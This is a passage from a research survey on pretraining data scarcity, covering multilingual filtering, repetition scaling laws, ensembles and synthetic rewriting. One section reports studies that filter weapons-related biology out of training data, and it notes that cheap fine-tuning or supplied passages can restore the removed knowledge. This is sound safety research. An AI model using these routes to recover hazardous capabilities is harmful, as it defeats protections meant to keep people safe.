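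Filters designed for English can worsen the shortage of text in other languages. A rule that requires common words such as "the" and "of" would delete Turkish pages, and a limit on average word length would penalise languages that form long words by adding endings. FineWeb2 therefore adapts FineWeb's rules to each language. When Yılmaz and colleagues built their Turkish corpus, they found no ready-made quality classifier to remove grammatical but worthless pages such as gambling advertisements.

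Like FineWeb-Edu's builders, the team started by having a large model grade a sample of pages, about 6,000 of them. A fastText classifier trained on these grades was right only about 54% of the time. A Turkish version of BERT was right 71% of the time and within one grade 94% of the time, but it could process only about 97 documents a second. The team therefore used the BERT model's decisions on 480,000 documents to train a new fastText classifier that only had to choose between keeping and discarding. It agreed with BERT on 94.4% of documents and processed 8,880 a second, which cuts the time for 100 million documents from 12 days to about three hours. Some of BERT's mistakes will have carried over to the new classifier, but the method should work for any language that has a few thousand graded pages and a decent small model.

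Developers can also rely on skills that a model has learned in English. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, but researchers could get basic French out of it. Yılmaz and colleagues cite mmBERT, a model that covers more than 1,800 languages, whose developers made large gains by adding the rarer languages only in the last phase of training. The model could hardly have learned each of these languages from so little text alone, so it must have reused much of what it had learned from other languages.

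Facts probably transfer between languages less well than grammar or reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that recall falls when a question differs from the wording in the training text, and a question in another language differs a great deal. A model that read about a treaty only in English may therefore fail to recall it in Turkish. If only Turkish documents describe how a local court works, the model cannot learn this from English text.

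### Removing a subject on purpose

The effect of a gap in the corpus is hard to measure when nobody knows exactly what is missing. Some researchers have deliberately left a subject out, usually to make models safer. They train one model on text that includes the subject and another on text that omits it, and the comparison shows what the second model would have learned from the missing text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training ones. A milder version used a classifier during mid-training to keep harmless science that the list had flagged. They measured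 the effect with questions on related biology that is not dangerous in itself.

| Test | No filter | Term list only | Classifier added in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

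Models trained on filtered data did about as well as chance when they could not compare the possible answers. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, where guessing gives 25%, filtering removed nearly half of the models' advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last column comes almost entirely from Lambada, the last-word test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improved general ability.

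The gap also lasted much longer than the effect of earlier safeguards. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, and training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. But that is less than a thousandth of the tokens in the original training run. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), puts the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

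In a similar experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which erased a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The team's most accurate classifier in a trial on model-written documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real web pages, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without a filter, evidently because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. OpenAI has also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for an open-weight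 model (one that anyone can download and modify), as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Why the gap grows with model size

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from an educational web corpus as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They compared deleting whole medical documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. The model trained with medical words and phrases hidden did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and it scored close to chance on medical exams. One of the filtered models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

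The difference between 30 and 7,000 suggests that a model learns a lot from passing mentions in documents about something else, such as a news story about a vaccine or a novel with a hospital scene. A model can therefore learn some of a subject from a corpus that lacks almost all specialist writing on it.

The gap grew as the models got larger. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. When predicting how a mutation changes a protein, the filtered models got 99% of the usual benefit of greater size for non-viral proteins, but only 36% for viral ones. Further training on viral proteins restored the lost ability to predict sequences, and cost at most about $80 in computing.

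Larger models are better at rare facts because they learn more from a few mentions, but size helps much less when almost every mention is gone. A model trained without the data still improves a little as it grows, while one trained with the data improves a lot. If a developer scales up a model whose corpus barely covers a trade or a language, the model may get better at it while falling further behind what it could have learned from a fuller corpus.

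### Information supplied at the time of use

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the removed biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Search can therefore undo much of the protection, just as it fills unintended gaps in a corpus. The developer of a closed model can control which documents the model can reach, but nobody can do that for a model that anyone can download. In an online post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it is insufficient on its own.

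Two later methods try to make removed knowledge harder to relearn, or easier to control. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a different approach, developed with the research company AE Studio and detailed in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The model gets a separate group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology, for example, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible models.

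In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject. The team measured how well the models predicted text, so the models' performance on real tasks is less certain. Some sensitive knowledge may also be too closely tied to general science for either method to separate. Neither method provides new evidence that a model could not use a document it was given.

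### Skills that nobody wrote down

Filtering works better on some things a model learns than on others. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text has not reliably made models better behaved, and they suspect this is because rudeness needs no precise knowledge. A model can pick it up from almost any large body of text. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning them.

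A missing fact is usually the easier gap to fill if someone has written it down. A developer can find the document, license it, repeat it during training or let the model look it up. A model can also write more text about the fact, but only if it already has the fact.

Many skills are missing from the corpus because nobody wrote them down. Public code repositories contain finished programs and sometimes a note about what changed, but rarely the failed attempts before a fix. A repair manual gives the correct torque for a bolt, but a mechanic learns from experience how a thread feels just before it strips. Searching more of the web, loosening the filters or translating the corpus would add little of this knowledge. A model can practise debugging on broken programs and run tests to see whether its repairs work, but for the mechanic's skill, someone has to record the work or let a machine try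 it.

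## Repeating text and learning more from a fixed corpus

When a developer cannot get more text on a subject, it can train repeatedly on the text it has, or change the training so that the model learns more from each document. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on each document only once, so nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work is recent.

### What a repeated token is worth

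Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on subsets of the C4 web corpus, some of them for hundreds of passes. To make the 2022 scaling law fit the results, they replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes give R = 3. R* is a constant, which they fitted at about 15.4. The formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth about 6% less than the one before. (Sedova and colleagues' formula for scarce medical text has the same form.)

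For 1 trillion unique tokens and four passes, e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, so D′ is 1 + 15.4 × 0.177, or about 3.7 trillion.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Value of a token on the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 82% |
| 16 | 10.6 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 trillion | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 trillion | 0% |

In the largest test by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. This result fits well with Epoch's allowance for repetition, which multiplies the effective data supply by 3 to 5. They also found that adding Python code to a small English corpus could double the effective amount of data, even on tests of ordinary language.

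### When repetition does harm

In this formula, further passes can stop helping but can never make a model worse. In practice, too many passes cause a model to overfit, which means it memorises the wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting, for example after 44 passes, but left the clearest cases out of their fit because the formula could not describe them.

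Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. With the usual settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first as they added passes over the text, then rose. Larger models did not solve this. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the team had tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each size.

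The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it there, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for their two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily with model size:

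L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss from about 3.60 to 3.47, and no model of any size gets below 3.43.

### Training several models on the same text

Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. They trained each model on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting values and a different document order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already did better than the estimated limit for a single model. Ensembles probably help because each model learns to rely on different features of the text. Large ensembles worked best when their members were slightly overfitted, with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay that suited a model used alone.

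| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data needed to match it with the usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, tuned size and passes | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The baseline in the first row already repeats its text, so the 5.17-fold data saving is on top of any gain from ordinary repetition. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold saving.

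An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this extra compute, the team generated new text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model trained alone, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text instead, the new model reached a loss of about 3.43, which was better than that of the model that generated the text.

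The team repeated the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and still found savings of at least five times. The fitted curves for the three recipes have almost the same slope, so they predict that the saving will persist in larger corpora. That is encouraging, but the largest experiment used less than an eight-thousandth as many tokens as Beam's corpus contains.

In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold data saving. Part of the saving came from better settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6%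 to 34.5% without any repetition, and the 73-billion-token run did not include this change. Strong weight decay did not help in this test.

### Larger models or more passes

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm from overfitting into the scaling law. They count every repeated token as fresh and then add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

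P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how easily a training recipe overfits. In the more detailed versions, which fit better, the penalty grows faster than proportionally.

To test the law, the team trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
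|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 law, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' law | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

With half as much compute, the 2022 law recommended a smaller model and eight passes, which gave a loss of 2.94. A developer who followed that law would have paid twice as much for a worse model.

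These results contradict the 2023 paper's advice to put extra compute into more passes rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the base formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated these constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' published runs instead of their own. The resulting formula explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-pass models. Refitting the formula to those models raised this to 99%, and the 2023 data then favoured larger models too.

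Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results. But it made models worse at every compute budget when they saw their text only once, so the higher setting is a poor choice for developers who have enough text to avoid repeating it.

### The Slowrun challenge

Q Labs, a research group, runs a public challenge called Slowrun, in which participants train on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb with unlimited compute. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard recipe trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much data. The models also ran part of their network several times for each prediction, which adds computation without adding parameters.

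In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build the ensemble with less compute. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two passes over the data and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, rather than starting every model from scratch. The high rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate lets it settle into a new one. After a warm-up, each copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, they use a small amount of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble.

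| Method | Total passes | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | About 10 times |
| Saved copies from two runs | 256 | 3.003 | About 12 times |
| Saved copies from five runs | 960 | 2.987 | About 12.9 times |

The new method matched the eight separate models after only about 56 passes, and further compute improved the results very little. By 960 passes, the models had processed 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.29 billion fresh tokens that the standard recipe would need for the same loss. The best 256-pass ensemble uses all 128 saved copies for every prediction, although 16 do almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but did not try it. Their data savings are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 times, because the baselines differ.

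Few developers can train for hundreds of passes, so the results for a few passes may be more useful. With four passes in total, one ordinary model reached a loss of 3.365. Four separate models with one pass each were much worse together, at 3.687, because none had trained for long enough. One model with four copies saved during the last pass reached 3.326.

### Whether large models gain less from repetition

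The 2023 law has the same R* for every model. Qin and colleagues found that this fits their experiments poorly. In their compute-data (CD) scaling law, R* depends on the size of the model and on how much fresh text it has per parameter:

R* = e^10.93 × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Here D is the number of fresh tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 1.5 for one with 7 billion. Repetition could therefore make the larger model's corpus worth at most about 2.5 times its original size in fresh text, compared with 16.4 times under the 2023 law. Qin and colleagues estimate that four passes are right only for models with around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that fewer are right for larger or more overtrained models.

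For a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 fresh tokens per parameter, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.25 times the corpus. If Epoch had used that figure instead of about 4, its projected date for using up the stock of text would be more than a year and a half earlier.

But the largest model in Qin and colleagues' experiments had 600 million parameters, and the CD law may overestimate the harm from repetition in larger models. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens, their constants predict a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, while the actual loss was 0.5% higher. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different corpora and settings.

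### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Each training pass hides different tokens, so even the hundredth pass over a document gives the model a different prediction task.

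*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that this makes diffusion models better at learning from repeated text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a larger scale, training a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes. It overtook an autoregressive model trained with matching settings. This happened later when there was more or better text, and earlier when both models were larger. Adding noise to the autoregressive model's input or parameters improved it, but it still did worse than the diffusion model.

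*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this explanation. It attributes most of the gain to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training 257-million-parameter models of both kinds on 100 million tokens.

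| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The small difference in the last column shows that much of diffusion's earlier advantage came from comparing it with an autoregressive model that was badly set up for repeated text. It does not show that diffusion is worse, because the diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss. However, Xu and colleagues compared models only up to 664 million parameters and did not repeat the experiment with 10 billion tokens of Python.

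Randomly hiding tokens still seems to help by itself. When Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the normal text and a copy with some tokens hidden, loss fell a little further at every model size up to 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that about 1.3 times as much text would have given the same improvement.

### How far the experiments reach

| Work | Largest single model (parameters) | Most unique text (tokens) |
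|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 5 billion | 6 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 billion | 4 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 100 million |
| Ni and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 10 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion |

Even the largest of these corpora is only 1.3% the size of Beam's. The uncertainty matters less for current general models, because Beam was trained on each document an average of only 1.7 times, and at that rate a repeat is almost as useful as fresh text under the 2023 law. It would matter a great deal to a developer planning ten passes over the whole web.

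For some languages, the small experiments use about as much text as developers actually have. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering the OSCAR web corpus leaves roughly 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A developer working in one of these languages could try strong weight decay and ensembles now, with little need to extrapolate from the experiments.

### The most that a larger model can save

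Larger models usually reach a given loss with less data, so a developer short of text can partly compensate by training a larger model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the 2022 scaling law limits this reduction in data. He puts the limit at roughly tenfold, which follows from the law's formula.

The law adds a model term, A/N^α, to a data term, B/D^β. At the compute-optimal split, moving a little compute from one to the other changes nothing, which requires

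α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The model term is therefore β/α times the data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.28 and 0.34, this ratio is 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no model term at all, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. Since the data term varies as 1/D^β, the developer could divide the amount of data by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

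Other fits give similar limits. Muennighoff and colleagues' exponents for C4 give 7.1, and Qin and colleagues' give 8.5.

The limit applies only to a model that starts at the compute-optimal split. A small, overtrained model has a much larger model term to remove. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon with about one-eightieth of the text. But the calculation assumes that the two terms add. If the larger term mostly determines the loss, as Huang and colleagues found, the saving would be less than 8.5-fold, and in the extreme case zero.

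### How much text people need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. His figure is reasonable, since 16 waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million words, or about 260 million tokens. He compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models and calls the gap close to a millionfold. The openly documented models of 2025 and 2026 trained on about 8 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, which is 40,000 to 180,000 times his estimate for a person.

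These ratios exaggerate the difference for any one skill, because the models also learn law, medicine and dozens of languages, and no single person learns all of these. Slowrun allows a fairer comparison, since its 100 million tokens are about half of what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. After 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble answered 49% of questions correctly on an easy school science test, where guessing gives about 25%. Most adults would surely do much better, although web pages are a poor substitute for a childhood of conversation and lessons.

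One common reply is that evolution gave people a long period of pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion letters with four possible values each can hold at most 0.75 gigabytes. The parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, about 2,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a trained model in the genome. Patel thinks it instead produced a very good way of learning, which takes far less space to describe. If so, humans still have an advantage in learning from limited data, and researchers might be able to find a comparable method.

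Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why models need so many examples of each new skill after pretraining, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is a good point about training, but a model can also use a manual in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The models trained without dangerous biology used passages on the subject in this way.

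Counting sensory input narrows the gap further. Patel estimates that the senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Epoch's rate of 30 tokens per second of video gives about 11 billion for 18 years of waking life, at the low end of that range. By that estimate, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have had about 3,000 times as much data as a person. Patel argues that the extra sensory data cannot be what matters, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. But this shows only that people can do without sight or without hearing, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves things, and a deaf child in a signing family gets plenty of language.

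Brain size explains less of the gap. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than a leading model, which Patel guesses has 5 trillion parameters. Under the 2022 law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Even after also counting the estimated 11 billion tokens of sensory input, a gap of about 700 times remains. The exact number means little, since synapses aren't equivalent to parameters or a second of sight to 30 words, but neither brain size nor sensory input comes close to explaining the whole difference.

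Patel thinks AI companies could automate common office work despite this inefficiency. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so it can pay for far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. This works only where the company can obtain or produce enough examples. He expects it to work less well in software engineering and other jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems.

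## Training on text written by models

Strong weight decay and ensembles help a model learn more from the documents a developer already has. A developer can also have a model write new documents, usually called synthetic data. The four main ways to do this differ in where the facts come from.

| Method | What the writing model receives | Main source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A web page and an instruction, such as to turn it into questions and answers | The page |
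| Expansion | A small source, which it explains many times from different angles | The source |
| Generation from prompts | A topic or a few keywords | The writing model |
| Distillation | A question or task for a stronger model to answer | The stronger model |

Rewriting and distillation overlap, because a model that rewrites a page about photosynthesis may correct a mistake or add a detail it learned in training. Tests of rewriting therefore often measure some distillation too.

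### How a rewriting pipeline works

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them written by a model. Nvidia used three classifiers to sort English pages from Common Crawl into five quality levels, then had a model rewrite only the best and the worst. Poor pages often contain useful facts mixed with errors and clutter, which a rewrite can remove. Good pages are scarce, so rewriting each one several times gives a model more text to train on without exact repetition.

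The program uses Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite each document. It first cuts the document into segments of whole lines, because the model tended to drop details from longer passages. It prompts the model to rewrite segments of poor pages in the style of Wikipedia. It does the same for good pages, and also prompts the model to produce questions with answers, a condensed passage, an extract of the useful knowledge and a list of key facts.

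Next, the program deletes unfinished outputs and those shorter than 50 tokens, and strips stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". It joins the Wikipedia-style segments back into documents and appends the questions and answers to the original text. The process turned 403 billion tokens of poor pages into 336 billion, and 451 billion tokens of good pages into about 1.5 trillion. The team did not check whether the rewrites were accurate.

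### Rewriting compared with repetition

Su and colleagues tested the rewrites by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one model on eight passes through the good documents. For another, they replaced four of those passes with rewrites, which raised the average score on ten tests from 55.8 to 56.7. In a separate comparison, rewriting the poor pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1, possibly because the writing model had introduced errors.

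Moonshot AI ran a similar test on factual knowledge while developing Kimi K2, its 2025 open model. It trained an early version on encyclopaedic text in three ways and tested each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. Most of the gain came from rewriting the text once, and using ten different rewrites added only about 1.5 points.

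*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger gains, but it comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and includes this method in its product. The paper's most useful experiment trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion different real tokens | 46.2 |
| 10 billion real tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2 |
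| 10 billion real tokens and rewrites of the same pages | 49.2 |
| Real tokens and DatologyAI's full method | 50.4 |

The rewrites did better than twice as much real text, so they must have offered something besides the facts on the pages. They may have presented those facts in a clearer or more test-like form, and they may have added knowledge from the model that wrote them, which had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. DatologyAI acknowledges that the continuations may have added such knowledge. Its headline result is that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 7.7 times fewer tokens than with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and 2.7 times fewer than with Nvidia's rewrites of good pages. Both figures leave out the compute spent on rewriting.

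Expansion is most useful when the source is tiny. In the 2024 paper *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions about 265 articles and books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens. Further training on the original texts did not help (39.5% correct before and 38.2% after). The researchers then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how these relate, which produced 455 million tokens. Training on the generated text raised the score to 56.2%.

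Expanding a dataset with generated text also has limits. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) warns that too many generated versions can crowd out the real text and make a model overfit to the generated text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) turned web documents into mathematics exercises, and the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

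### How much to mix in, and which model should write it

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. They mixed Common Crawl text with one of three kinds of model-written text: clean rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, or textbook chapters generated from keywords. Training only on rewrites was no faster than training only on the crawl. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds crawl reached the same loss as the crawl alone 5 to 10 times faster, and the best share of rewrites settled near 30%. Training only on textbook chapters gave notably worse results, and in small runs their best share was usually below 5%.

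The speed-up is probably overstated, because the team compared the mixtures with an unfiltered crawl. The figure of 30% depends on the test. Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text and left out code and mathematics. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used 12 benchmarks in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and got the best results when 60–80% of the text was synthetic.

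Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web pages. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half real and half rewritten. Models trained with Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 13.1, compared with 13.8 for models trained only on DCLM's filtered web text. Models trained with pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.3, and those trained with pages rewritten as tables, tutorials or lists of common questions also beat DCLM.

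Some of this gain may come from practice with the format of the tests. The instruction for tables also asks for a question and answer, and models trained on the table rewrites did best on a test of answering questions about a passage. They did worse on everyday common sense than models trained on DCLM. Training on rewrites without real pages lowered scores, from 14.3 to 12.3 for tutorial rewrites.

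Using a larger model to write the training text did not help much. Rewrites by Google's Gemma 3 scored 13.8 with 270 million parameters, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote no better training text than one with 8 billion, although a 3-billion-parameter model was too small.

When models rewrite training text, variety may matter more than neatness. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics rewrites, Qwen 3 always produced a complete problem and solution, while the similar-sized SmolLM2 did so 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher (16.6 against 14.5, averaged over four formats). In a larger sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen's outputs began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. But SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting, so variety is not the only possible explanation.

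### The largest test of 2026

The largest published test of 2026, measured by training compute, seems to be the one that Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran with models of 22 billion parameters and 10²² FLOP. They mixed FineWeb-Edu with rewrites by SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and included the compute for rewriting in the budget:

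C = 6ND + 4MSD

N and M are the parameter counts of the new model and the model that writes the rewrites, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of those tokens that come from rewrites. Reading the original page and writing the new version each take about 2M operations per token. When S is 32%, rewriting takes less than 2% of the compute budget for a new model with 22 billion parameters. For a new model with 200 million parameters, rewriting would take nearly twice as much compute as training. This partly explains why the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²².

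Roberts and colleagues predicted the 32% share from much smaller training runs, then trained four large models with different shares. The predicted share gave the lowest average loss across 16 kinds of text. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers.

| Text | Real text only | 32% rewrites | SmolLM2, the writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
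| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages from C4 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Code in 100 languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

A third of the average gain comes from code. SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than FineWeb-Edu contains, so its rewrites evidently passed on some of that knowledge. The rewrites made no difference to predictions of ordinary web pages. But the model trained partly on them predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with a tenth of the training compute, so a model can outperform the one that wrote part of its training data.

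Real text was plentiful in that experiment, but a second one allowed only 5 billion tokens of it. The team trained the rewriting model on those same tokens, made it the same size as the new model, and used only 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite, so little outside knowledge could get in. Even so, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of real text and rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on repeated real text. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the real text to 71% with enough for 24. Repeating real text did slightly better on question answering up to six passes.

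This is the strongest evidence that rewriting does more than pass on a better model's knowledge. Qin and colleagues use a scaling law to determine when to switch from repeating text to paraphrasing it, and they project that paraphrases stop helping above about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample. But that model had plenty of fresh text, and the model that did the rewriting had more knowledge of code, so the comparison is not clean. Nobody seems to have tested rewriting at that size when fresh text is scarce.

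Generating training text should be affordable for large models. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write useful text from a small corpus. Training and running the generator accounted for 27% of the total cost when the model trained on its text had 400 million parameters, and 19% when that model had 1.1 billion.

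### Copying a stronger model's answers

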